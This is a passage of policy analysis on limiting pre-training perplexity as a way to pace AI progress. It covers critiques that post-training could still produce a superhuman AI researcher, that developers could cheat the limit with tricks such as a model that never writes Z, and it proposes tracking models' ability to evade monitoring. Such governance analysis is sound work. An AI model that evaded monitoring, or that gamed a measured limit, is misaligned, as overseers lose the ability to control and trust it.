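Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think saturation might come too late to matter. They find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter AI despite the limit. They still support the proposal as a start, but would add restrictions on other kinds of progress.

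They also worry that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the limit were later relaxed, or one company broke it, pretraining could improve very quickly, and RL's share of the gain would fall as sharply as it had risen.

A company could also cheat. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch something so obvious, but they might miss subtler versions or be unsure whether a new training objective counts as cheating. A developer that got away with it would have no reason to shift compute towards RL.

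Kaplan would also track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A limit on the capability of finished models wouldn't push developers towards RL in the same way, because gains from either kind of training would count towards it, and developers could use whichever mix was cheapest.
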